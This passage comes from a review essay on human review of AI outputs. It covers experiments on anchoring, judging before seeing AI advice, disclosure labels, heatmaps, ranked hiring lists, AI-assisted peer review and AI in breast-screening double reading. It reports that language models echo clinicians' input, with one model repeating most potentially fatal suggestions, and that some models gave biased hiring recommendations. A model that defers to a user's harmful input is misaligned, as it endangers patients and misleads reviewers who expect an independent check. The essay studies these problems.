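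These sessions were too short for any of the longer-term effects to appear. The law students worked for four hours including training, the doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes, and each Greek teacher graded one exercise. Their decisions also had no effect on any pupil, patient or debtor. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful. They might also make an official more reluctant to overrule a system if she would have to answer for a mistake, and a gift card or a charitable donation can't reproduce that pressure.

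Errors that researchers invent may also fall on different cases from the errors a model makes. A researcher can attach a wrong answer to an easy case that almost any reviewer would have got right alone, so the wrong answer can lower accuracy a lot. A model's errors are more likely to fall on cases that people also find difficult. For the 14 healthy women whom the commercial tool wrongly flagged, the median reader was wrong 79% of the time before seeing any AI marks.

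## Experiments that change when and how reviewers see the answer

An organisation that can't make its model more accurate can still decide when reviewers see the model's answer, whether they know where it came from and what appears beside it. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly with doctors and in small experiments. Several teams recommend that reviewers judge first. Amoei and colleagues, for example, want clinicians to record their own judgment in every case before the model's answer appears, in everyday work as well as in audits.

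### Judging before the answer appears

Judging a case before seeing the model's answer keeps that answer from anchoring a reviewer's initial judgment, but may protect the final judgment much less. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people from Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rate the probability of each defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system also gave an assessment, which fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half the participants saw the AI's assessment before giving their own judgment, and the others saw it afterwards.

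In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong assessment. When the judge-first group then saw that assessment, with buttons to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer. The AI-first group had scored 34.2% on the same screen, and chance could explain the difference between the groups. At least 17 of the 49 people who had been right on their own gave up the right answer.

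Across both groups, only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's answer outright, while 58 gave the right answer and the other 67 answered "medium". A log of overrides would record 125 people as overruling the AI, although more than half of them still got the case wrong.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, found a smaller effect of the same kind. The AI was wrong in three cases. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. Where the testimony pointed to innocence, people who judged first gave an average rating of 18, and people who had seen the AI's wrong assessment gave 28. Where it pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The advantage of judging first disappeared again once everyone had seen the AI's assessment. In the end, 31.3% of the judge-first group and 29.5% of the AI-first group got all three cases right.

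Two earlier experiments that Agudo and colleagues summarise were more encouraging. In one, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and they were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing an algorithm's prediction and another afterwards. In the other, people tried to identify which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrate, and wrong advice misled them less if they had answered before seeing it.

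Professionals may not do better than lay people. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI system's recommended BI-RADS category, but the researchers had secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the recommendation first, they followed 65 of 180 altered ones (36.1%). When they judged the mammogram before seeing the recommendation, they changed a correct answer to match the altered one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). Some of the 65 may have been mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway, but all 61 replaced a correct answer, so judging first seems to have protected their final decisions little, if at all.

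Suppose the employer's reviewer switches to the model's answer about as often as the endoscopists in the Barrett's oesophagus study, who also judged first. Before seeing the filter's decisions, she identifies 240 of the 300 wrong exclusions. She then sees the filter's "reject" on each one and changes her mind about a third of them, so only 160 people get back into the process. Judging first still helps, because the employer has a record of the other 80 and can have someone look at them again. It loses most of the benefit if it keeps only her final decisions.

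### What judging first costs

People who have committed to an answer may be harder to persuade when the model is right. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four experiments with more than 300 clinicians, who judged each case, saw an AI system's advice and then gave a final answer. When the advice was wrong and the clinicians had been right, they kept their answer about five times as often as they gave it up. But when the advice was right and they had been wrong, they kept their wrong answer about twice as often as they corrected it. Campagner and colleagues call this self-anchoring.

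It was strongest among twelve radiologists who looked for injuries on 120 knee scans. They rarely changed a right answer, but they kept a wrong one six or seven times as often as they corrected it. Campagner and colleagues estimate that the advice prevented about one error in every 19 decisions. For doctors reading heart traces, who were right only 56% of the time without it, the advice prevented about one error in every five decisions.

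None of the clinicians saw the advice before making their own judgment, so these experiments can't show that judging first caused the stubbornness. The radiologists were right 79% of the time without help and the AI was right 80% of the time, so they had little reason to prefer its answers to their own, and they couldn't tell which of their own answers needed correcting.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing doctors a model's analysis before they answered with showing it afterwards. They gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour, with help from a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85% on average, while those who answered first scored 75% before they saw it and 82% after revising their answers. Chance could explain the three-point difference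 in final scores, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment. The judge-first group took slightly longer, 688 seconds per case compared with 631, although that difference could also be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the judge-first average rose to 723 seconds and the difference in time became statistically significant.

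The model alone scored at least as well as either group, so relying on it was usually a good idea. Because Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors, the trial can't show which order is safer when the model is wrong.

### The model can anchor on the reviewer

Judging first creates another problem if the model is then given the reviewer's answer, because the model's answer may shift toward it. Amoei and colleagues cite 58 cases from the Everett trial as evidence. The model matched all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. The 3% is a baseline, since the model wrote those lists without any doctor's input and Everett and colleagues compared them with unaided doctors' lists. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

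Doctors in the judge-first group had pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), shows that the model was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's input. This was supposed to prevent copying, but it clearly didn't work. A doctor might have taken the model's agreement as confirmation, when the model had partly repeated her own answers.

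*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on a larger scale, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models. The researchers gave each model the case alone, then the case with an expert's reasoning, and told it to do its own analysis. Seeing the expert's reasoning raised the share of answers with at least three of the expert's diagnoses from 65.8% to 93.5%. It also raised the share that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, but the expert's list always contained that diagnosis, so some of the gain came from copying.

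Misleading input had a smaller effect on average. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often than when they worked alone. The effect ranged from a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost no change for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters had judged capable of causing a death. Models newer than these may be harder to mislead, but models of similar age differed enough that it seems worth testing each one.

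Lopez and colleagues tested two fixes that worked fairly well. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading input in all three models they tried it on. They also ran every model 20 times per case and kept only the suggestions that appeared in more than half the runs. The share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated then fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. An employer that wants an independent second opinion can more simply give the model the application without the reviewer's notes, then compare its answer with the reviewer's.

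### Telling reviewers who judged first

Telling a reviewer whether the first opinion came from a person or a machine takes almost no effort. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested the effect of doing so with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI tool each acted as first reader and marked suspicious areas with boxes. Four other radiologists then read every woman's mammogram with one first reader's boxes on the screen, and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. The researchers randomly chose whether the boxes came from the AI or a radiologist and, separately, whether to tell the second reader which it was. One author works for Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI tool.

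The AI alone judged 74.0% of breasts correctly, below the radiologists' average of 84.5%, because it raised more false alarms. The higher figures for the AI in the paper's abstract are the results after a second radiologist had reviewed its work. The final decisions were 80.8% accurate when the AI read first and 85.0% accurate when a radiologist did.

The second readers seemed better at correcting the AI than at correcting their colleagues. After adjustment for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when that opinion came from the AI (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Sossavi and colleagues see this as greater scrutiny of the AI, but the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot, and the adjustment doesn't account for how obvious a mistake was. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large, harmless calcium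 deposits but only 21% of those over benign masses.

Most of the corrections removed false alarms. The counts for all first readers, human and AI, are:

| First reader | Second reader right | Second reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 20 | 32 |
| Raised a false alarm | 193 | 201 |
| Marked a cancer correctly | 303 | 13 |
| Passed a healthy breast | 943 | 55 |

The second readers found only 20 of the 52 missed cancers. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly as first reader, but none that a radiologist had marked correctly. This helps explain why a second reading raised sensitivity from 84.3% to 90.7% when a radiologist had gone first, but only from 83.6% to 85.2% when the AI had. The second readers' readiness to reject the AI's marks spared some healthy women a call-back but left some cancers undetected.

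Disclosure increased corrections. Second readers corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of cases (84 of 440) when they knew who the first reader was and 13.6% (60 of 440) when they didn't (p = 0.029). These figures combine mistakes by the AI and by radiologists, so they don't show that the label "AI" in particular made people more careful. Disclosure didn't prevent dismissals, since seven of the 13 happened with it and six without.

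More than a third of the women had cancer, which probably made the second readers more vigilant than they would be in ordinary screening. The comparison between disclosed and concealed readings is more trustworthy than either percentage alone, because the same radiologists did both and the cancers were evenly spread.

The result still may not carry over to other reviewers. The Greek teachers in the experiment by Goulas and colleagues deferred more to an overly harsh grade when they thought it came from an AI. The radiologists had spent half an hour on practice cases and read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, while the teachers knew much less about their supposed grader. A label may help mainly when the reviewer knows what mistakes to expect from the source.

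### Explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer if it gives her something to check. In Pesapane's study, the radiologists read the same 200 mammograms again with heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope, when they saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed 17.8% of the altered recommendations, compared with 36.1% without heatmaps. When they judged first, they changed a right answer to match an altered recommendation in 17.2% of cases, compared with 33.9% without heatmaps. The least experienced radiologists improved most when they saw the recommendation first, with the share of altered recommendations they followed falling from 41.7% to 20.0%, but each experience group contained only two people.

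This is a large effect, and the design probably exaggerates it. Every radiologist read the mammograms first without AI, then with the AI's recommendation, and then with heatmaps as well, in sessions at least a month apart, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The alterations are a bigger concern. If the researchers changed only the recommended category, the heatmap would still have shown what the AI actually found, and might have revealed the alteration. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may make the mistake look better supported.

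Other experiments are less favourable to explanations. Heatmaps on their own made people less accurate at reading X-rays in a study described earlier, and doctors abandoned far more correct answers when a language model's wrong advice came with a supporting citation. In the knee-scan experiment, half the scans came with heatmaps. Campagner and colleagues found that these brought confident radiologists slightly closer to appropriate reliance on the AI, while less confident ones did better with the advice alone. The experiment included only twelve radiologists, so the result justifies little more than a larger experiment.

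### Confidence and selective display

Showing reviewers a model's confidence could, in principle, help them decide when to defer to it. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78% of them at separating normal from abnormal scans, yet giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar attributed this to the radiologists giving the output too little weight. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and the AI's uncertain answers made radiologists perform worse.

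Rajpurkar therefore proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's answer only when they are unsure. This would stop the AI's uncertain answers from distracting clinicians who are already confident. But nobody would catch the AI's confident mistakes, and a clinician who was confidently wrong would never see the AI's answer.

Telling reviewers how accurate the system is overall might be safer. In a 2019 experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and its 68% accuracy rate. They changed only a minority of their predictions. The researchers attributed this partly to the 32% error rate, but everyone had also made their own prediction first, so it's hard to say how much the accuracy figure contributed.

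### Forced reflection and planted errors

Asking people to slow down and question their first impression may not be enough to prevent errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which teaching medical students this approach, known as cognitive forcing, failed to reduce diagnostic errors. That trial didn't involve AI, so it is weak evidence about reviewers who check a model's output.

In the Everett trial, after the doctor and the model had both analysed a case, the software could produce a table of where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. Both groups in this trial did significantly better than doctors using conventional resources, whereas doctors using an ordinary language model in an earlier trial with the same cases had not. Everett and colleagues credit the new design. But practice with these tools may also have helped, since 32% of the doctors in the earlier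 trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. A trial that randomly gave some doctors the table and others only the model's answer would show how much the table helps.

The table also failed to appear in 10% of judge-first cases. Consulting the model could still do harm, since scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 judge-first cases after the doctor saw the model's analysis, though they rose in 52.

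An organisation could also try to keep reviewers alert by planting items with deliberately wrong model answers. Seeing many errors doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Pesapane's radiologists followed about a third of the 60 altered recommendations they saw among 200 mammograms, though nobody told them which ones were wrong. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, starting with three wrong figures didn't make workers more accurate either. Planted errors might work better if reviewers soon learned which ones they had missed, but neither experiment tested this.

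Planted errors can at least show whether a reviewer is paying attention. The employer could label 20 suitable applicants "reject" and mix them into the pile. A reviewer who catches 80% of wrong exclusions would find fewer than 12 of the 20 only about 1% of the time, while one who catches 40% would find 12 or more about 6% of the time. The planted applicants would have to be about as hard to recognise as the filter's real mistakes. If they were real people, the employer would also have to remove the false labels before sending rejection letters.

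## Reviewing ranked lists and shortlists

An employer can plant wrongly rejected applicants in a pile only if its software rejects people. If the software only ranks applicants, those below the point where the reviewer stops reading are excluded without anyone deciding against them, so the employer has no rejections to check or overrides to count.

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about each vacancy. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies. On average, recruiters saw 106 CVs per vacancy, some only as summaries in the search results, and contacted 23 people. Most of the other CVs were presumably irrelevant, but the records can't show how many good candidates the recruiters never reached.

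Position also matters among the candidates a reviewer does see. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) cites earlier research in which people strongly favoured the top items of a list even when researchers had manipulated the order. Other work it cites attributes this partly to trust in the system that made the ranking. The scores behind the order can differ very little. In one list the paper took from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers, the first candidate had a relevance score of 0.869 and the tenth had 0.834.

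### The chance of rescuing a misranked candidate

A reviewer can rescue a suitable candidate with a low rank only if she opens the application and then sees that the person is suitable:

chance of rescue = chance she examines that rank × chance she recognises a suitable person there

Suppose the invented employer replaces its filter with a ranking. The top 4,000 applicants include 1,200 suitable people, and the other 300 are ranked lower. The reviewer reads the top 4,000 applications and has time for 730 more, most of them ranked just below those. She recognises 80% of the suitable people whose applications she reads.

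| Position | Suitable people | Share of applications she reads | Suitable people she reads | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,001–5,000 | 120 | 50% | 60 | 48 |
| 5,001–7,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 8 |
| 7,001–10,000 | 80 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 300 | | 71 | 57 |

She is as careful as the blind reviewer who recovered 240 of the 300, but she rescues only 57. If training raised her recognition rate to 95%, she would rescue 67, and even a perfect reviewer couldn't rescue more than 71. If she instead read twice as many applications at each level, she would rescue 113. If she sees the ranks, and a low one makes her dismiss half the suitable people she would otherwise have recognised, her total falls from 57 to 28.

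### Experiments with recommended candidates

Most hiring experiments show participants every candidate, so they test whether people recognise a good candidate, not whether they would read far enough down a ranked list to find one. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 online participants in the United States to choose three of five applicants to interview. Each set contained two white men and two men who were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian, all with CVs of similar quality, plus one unqualified applicant. Participants had four minutes per set. They completed one set without AI, then three with a simulated AI whose recommendations were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias was based on how strongly three real language models favoured white applicants.

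The table shows the results for highly paid jobs. The last column is the estimated chance that a participant picked more white than non-white applicants.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring white applicants | Participants favouring white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
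| Moderate bias against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices matched the AI's rate almost exactly when the bias was moderate, but differed from it by about 10 percentage points when the bias was severe, and by about 15 points for low-paid jobs. Severe bias still moved their choices much further from the 49% they started with. The larger difference under severe bias could mean that participants resisted it slightly more, but careless choices could also explain it, because when an AI always favours one group, they can only move the result back towards the middle. Each participant also saw just one set with moderate bias, which is too few to notice a pattern. A recruiter who sees hundreds of lists has a better chance of noticing one if she looks for it.

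Some evidence suggests that people discount a bias they recognise. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias changed choices by about 4 points on average when it fitted common stereotypes about race and status, and by about 49 points when it went against them. This analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the recommendations' importance only after making their choices. Wilson and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on the AI when they noticed its bias.

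Everyone did the set without AI first, so the experiment can't show whether judging unaided first helps. Before seeing any CVs, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures automatic associations between groups and status. Their choices seemed about 13 points less stereotyped, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so the AI's recommendations mostly broke ties, and participants who followed them did not pass over a better candidate. Breaking ties the same way every time can still discriminate against a whole group, but the experiment doesn't show how often people would overlook a clearly stronger applicant whom the AI had marked down.

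Telling professionals about the bias may not help much either. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had actually done at adding up numbers or repaying money. One group worked alone, another saw recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from an AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. That group still followed its AI as often as the second group followed the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

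The biased hiring model was also more accurate in testing (91% compared with 85%), so following it could have been the profitable choice. The professionals could also have followed both systems equally often without following either closely, and an early summary of the project by EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that they "largely ignored AI advice". The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, which is consistent with people overriding it to suit their own preferences.

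### Recruiters who can search beyond the list

The Jobindex records are more favourable to human review. For each vacancy, recruiters could look at 100 candidates recommended by an AI system before running their own searches, or they could skip the list. Kaya and Bogers, the first of whom works for Jobindex, measured gender balance by dividing the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. If recruiters had simply contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when they skipped the list and 0.85 when they looked at it first. (The paper gives the second difference as 0.063, but its own averages, 0.813 and 0.854, differ by 0.041.)

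Recruiters chose which vacancies to use the list for, and this could account for much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. The ratio among the AI's top candidates was 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters looked at the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they didn't look. The two groups of vacancies therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter acted. The ratio also compares all available men and women, not equally qualified ones, so a value below 1 doesn't by itself prove discrimination.

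Still, the recruiters didn't copy the AI's gender balance the way Wilson's participants copied its racial balance. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters, while the American CVs made race obvious. The recruiters could also search for candidates outside the AI's list, which gives low-ranked candidates another way to reach them. The ratio was 0.79 among the people they contacted from the list and 0.88 among those they found by searching afterwards.

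AI assistance can also improve the quality of a shortlist. In two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen using information from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from CVs. This gain might come more from the extra information in an interview than from the AI's judgment of it. The pass rate measures precision, so it can't show how many suitable people the shortlist missed.

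Better software may make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier study of what its researcher called "falling asleep at the wheel." Experienced recruiters in that study benefited more from a lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had a higher-quality one.

### Peer review with a shared model

Scientific conferences also narrow many submissions to a shortlist, but they usually ask several people to review each paper. Having several reviewers protects authors less if the reviewers all consult the same model.

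*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer. They took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated computing credits. Senior committee members could read the AI review when deciding which papers would advance to a second phase, where papers received more human reviews and authors could respond.

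A voluntary survey received 5,834 responses, each about a single human or AI review. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more and contained more technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 47% said the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed something a human would probably have caught.

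Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. This is weak evidence that the reviews had little influence. People may not notice that they have anchored on something, and the conference's more than 28,000 committee members sent in only about 1,400 responses about AI reviews. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show how the reviews affected acceptance.

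Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews, partly because their reviews are too alike. They generated AI reviews for 60 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference and compared the wording and content of reviews of the same paper. The average similarity was 0.88 for AI reviews and 0.81 for human ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Having a language model rewrite a paper, with no new research, also raised its AI scores by an average of 0.45 points.

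Two good reviewers should notice the same serious flaw, so similar reviews don't necessarily share mistakes. The low correlation with human scores could partly reflect inconsistent human scoring. Papers with planted errors are a better test of whether a shared model causes reviewers to make the same mistakes.

Even so, the concern is reasonable. Suppose each of three reviewers notices a serious flaw half the time and their misses are independent. All three then miss it in 12.5% of flawed papers. Now suppose they all copy a model that catches 64% of flaws, the share of 783 planted errors that the AAAI system caught. Each reviewer catches more flaws than before, but all three miss the same 36%. If they instead work alone and the conference adds the model's review to theirs, as AAAI did, everyone misses the flaw in only 4.5% of flawed papers, provided the model's misses are unrelated to theirs.

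Human reviewing is already very inconsistent, as defenders of AI reviews can point out. Baumann and colleagues themselves cite a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference, which found that a paper's acceptance depended a lot on which reviewers it got. An author whose good paper is rejected by chance is no better off than one whose paper a model misjudged. But after a chance rejection, the author can submit the paper elsewhere and may get reviewers who see its value. If the next conference's reviewers consult the same model, they may repeat its mistake, much as the simulated job applicants received similar rankings from every employer.

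Reviewers may use the same model even if the conference doesn't provide one. A detector labelled 21% of the 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. If those reviews were spread at random over papers with four reviews each, about a fifth of papers would have at least two AI-generated reviews. The reviewers may have used different models, and models differ in how many errors they find. When *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested three models with the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

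### Changing what reviewers see in a list

Showing candidates in random order removes the advantage of being at the top, but it also loses the useful information in the ranking. If the employer's reviewer read the same number of applications, 4,730, in random order, she would see about 142 of the 300 low-ranked suitable people instead of 71. But she would see only 568 of the 1,200 suitable people in the top 4,000. Random order makes more sense for a shortlist that she will read to the end.

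In 2020, Sühr and colleagues tested how the order of a short list affects people's choices. They had 1,079 online participants choose four of ten TaskRabbit candidates for each of three jobs: shopping, event staffing and help with moving. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. Participants saw TaskRabbit's order, a random order or a "fair" order that moved women up to reflect their share of the site's workers. The researchers also swapped the genders in some lists.

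Fair ranking generally increased the selection of the under-represented group, but it helped less for jobs where participants had a persistent gender preference. It worked better when the under-represented candidates had profiles similar to everyone else's. Some participants deliberately chose from the bottom of the list to give inexperienced people a chance. All ten candidates fitted on one page, so the experiment couldn't measure what happens to candidates nobody scrolls down to see. Fair ranking requires knowing which group is losing out, so it would not help an applicant whom the software ranked low because of an unfamiliar job title.

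Hiding the scores is meant to stop reviewers deferring to them, but it achieves little if the order is still visible, because a reviewer can tell that the model rated the applicant in position 6,000 poorly. The employer could use the ranking to decide which applications go into a batch, then shuffle the batch and remove the scores. The reviewer would still spend most of her time on promising applicants, without knowing how the model ranked each one. There is little direct evidence on how well this works in hiring.

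There is also little direct evidence on reading a random share of low-ranked applications, but it is easy to calculate how many fewer suitable people the reviewer would rescue. Suppose she spends 430 of her 730 extra readings on positions 4,001 to 5,000, and the other 300 on a random sample of everyone else below the top 4,000. She would rescue about 52 people, compared with 57 before. About 11 of the 52 would come from the random sample. After allowing for the fifth of suitable people she fails to recognise, the employer could estimate that the 5,570 applications she sampled from contained about 250 suitable people.

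## Trials of double reading in breast screening

Breast screening programmes are unusually good places to study reviewers, partly because, unlike most employers, they find out about many of their mistakes. In most European countries two radiologists read every mammogram, so researchers can change what one of them sees without redesigning the service. The programmes are also very large, which matters because only about one screened woman in a hundred has cancer.

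Misses come to light through interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Programme sensitivity combines these with the cancers found at screening:

programme sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

*Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis (Gommers, 2026), reports that screening in the Netherlands found 6,303 cancers in 2024, and that about 2,200 women a year are diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of a clear result. The sensitivity of screening there is therefore about 74%.

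Some interval cancers grow after the scan and overlapping tissue hides others, so not all of them are readers' mistakes. Radiologists who look back at the earlier mammograms judge that 14% to 35% of interval cancers were missed, although Gommers notes that this is subjective. Cancers that nobody could have seen should be about equally common under two ways of reading, so they matter less in a comparison. Overdiagnosis is a bigger complication, because up to 10% of the cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, and finding more of those raises sensitivity without preventing any interval cancers.

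### Blind and non-blind second readers

The best evidence on hiding one human reader's decision from another comes from a study without AI. In *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015) studied 87,487 scans from the south of the Netherlands and collected two years of follow-up. The second radiologist could see the first one's decision only in alternate months.

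| | Second reader blind | Second reader not blind |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 44,491 | 42,996 |
| Women called back | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| False alarms | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 scans | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Programme sensitivity | 83% | 76% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the difference in cancers found at screening was not (p = 0.14). For every 1,000 women, blind reading would lead to 0.9 more cancers found, 0.6 fewer interval cancers and 4.4 more call-backs. That is about five extra call-backs for each extra cancer found, close to the programme's usual ratio.

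The programme called back every woman on whom the two radiologists disagreed, so a second reader couldn't prevent a call-back that the first reader wanted. Seeing the first decision could therefore change the outcome only when the first reader had passed the scan. Unless first readers also changed their habits, the lost cancers were ones that a second reader would have caught if she hadn't known that a colleague had seen nothing wrong. In terms of the hiring example, these are wrong exclusions that a second reviewer let stand.

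Alternating months is a weaker design than randomising women. Everyone screened in the same month had the same kind of reading, so anything else that differed between months could affect the result. Most Dutch screening units are mobile, for example, so women screened in March may live in different towns from those screened in April. Holidays could also change which radiologists are on duty. Randomisation would have split the women screened each day between the two methods. The study also had only about a dozen months of each method, so a significance test that treats each scan as independent would overstate the certainty. However, switching every month spreads slow changes, such as new equipment, across both groups.

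Klompenhouwer and colleagues recommend blind reading even though it leads to more call-backs. Dutch radiologists now assess scans independently, according to Gommers. When two disagree, one looks at the scan again and can ask for a third opinion.

### What the readers saw in four studies of AI

Four studies tested AI in working screening services. They put it at different points in the process and showed radiologists different things.

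| Study | What the AI did | What the radiologists saw |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Chose which scans got one reader and which got two, and marked suspicious areas | The AI's risk score from the start and its marks at the end of the reading. Second readers also saw the first reader's opinion |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Acted as a separate reader | No AI results until a consensus meeting |
| GEMINI, Scotland | Flagged scans after the routine decision | No AI results until the routine decision was final, then marked areas on the scans it flagged |
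| Córdoba, Spain | Passed low-risk scans as normal and supported the reading of the rest | AI support on the scans that it had not passed |

### MASAI

MASAI is the only one of the four that randomised women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result for 105,934 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the control group. Chance could explain that difference, but the result met the trial's aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

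Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, count 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. Only 7.2% of the scans in the AI group had two readers.

The rise in sensitivity came almost entirely from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists found 338 in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but judging by the rates, the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers. Chance may account for some of the gap, and some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced after follow-up ended. Others might never have caused harm, although each group had only three of the low-grade, non-invasive cancers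 that raise the most concern about overdiagnosis. The next screening round should help settle this, because cancers found early in one round can't turn up in the next.

This trial was designed to let the AI influence the radiologists. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high risk. The radiologists saw the 1-to-10 score in their worklist and on the screen. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists were supposed to switch these marks on only after looking at the scan without them.

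Second readers in this part of Sweden normally see the first reader's opinion, and they did so in both groups of MASAI. The trial therefore compared AI-supported reading with unblinded double reading, which did worse than blinded double reading in the Dutch study. Sensitivity was nearly 7 percentage points higher in the AI group, about the same as the Dutch gain from blinding the second reader. The two programmes differ too much for a direct comparison, and blinding saves no work, but MASAI can't show that its method finds more cancers than two radiologists reading blind to each other's opinions would.

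### ScreenTrustCAD and GEMINI

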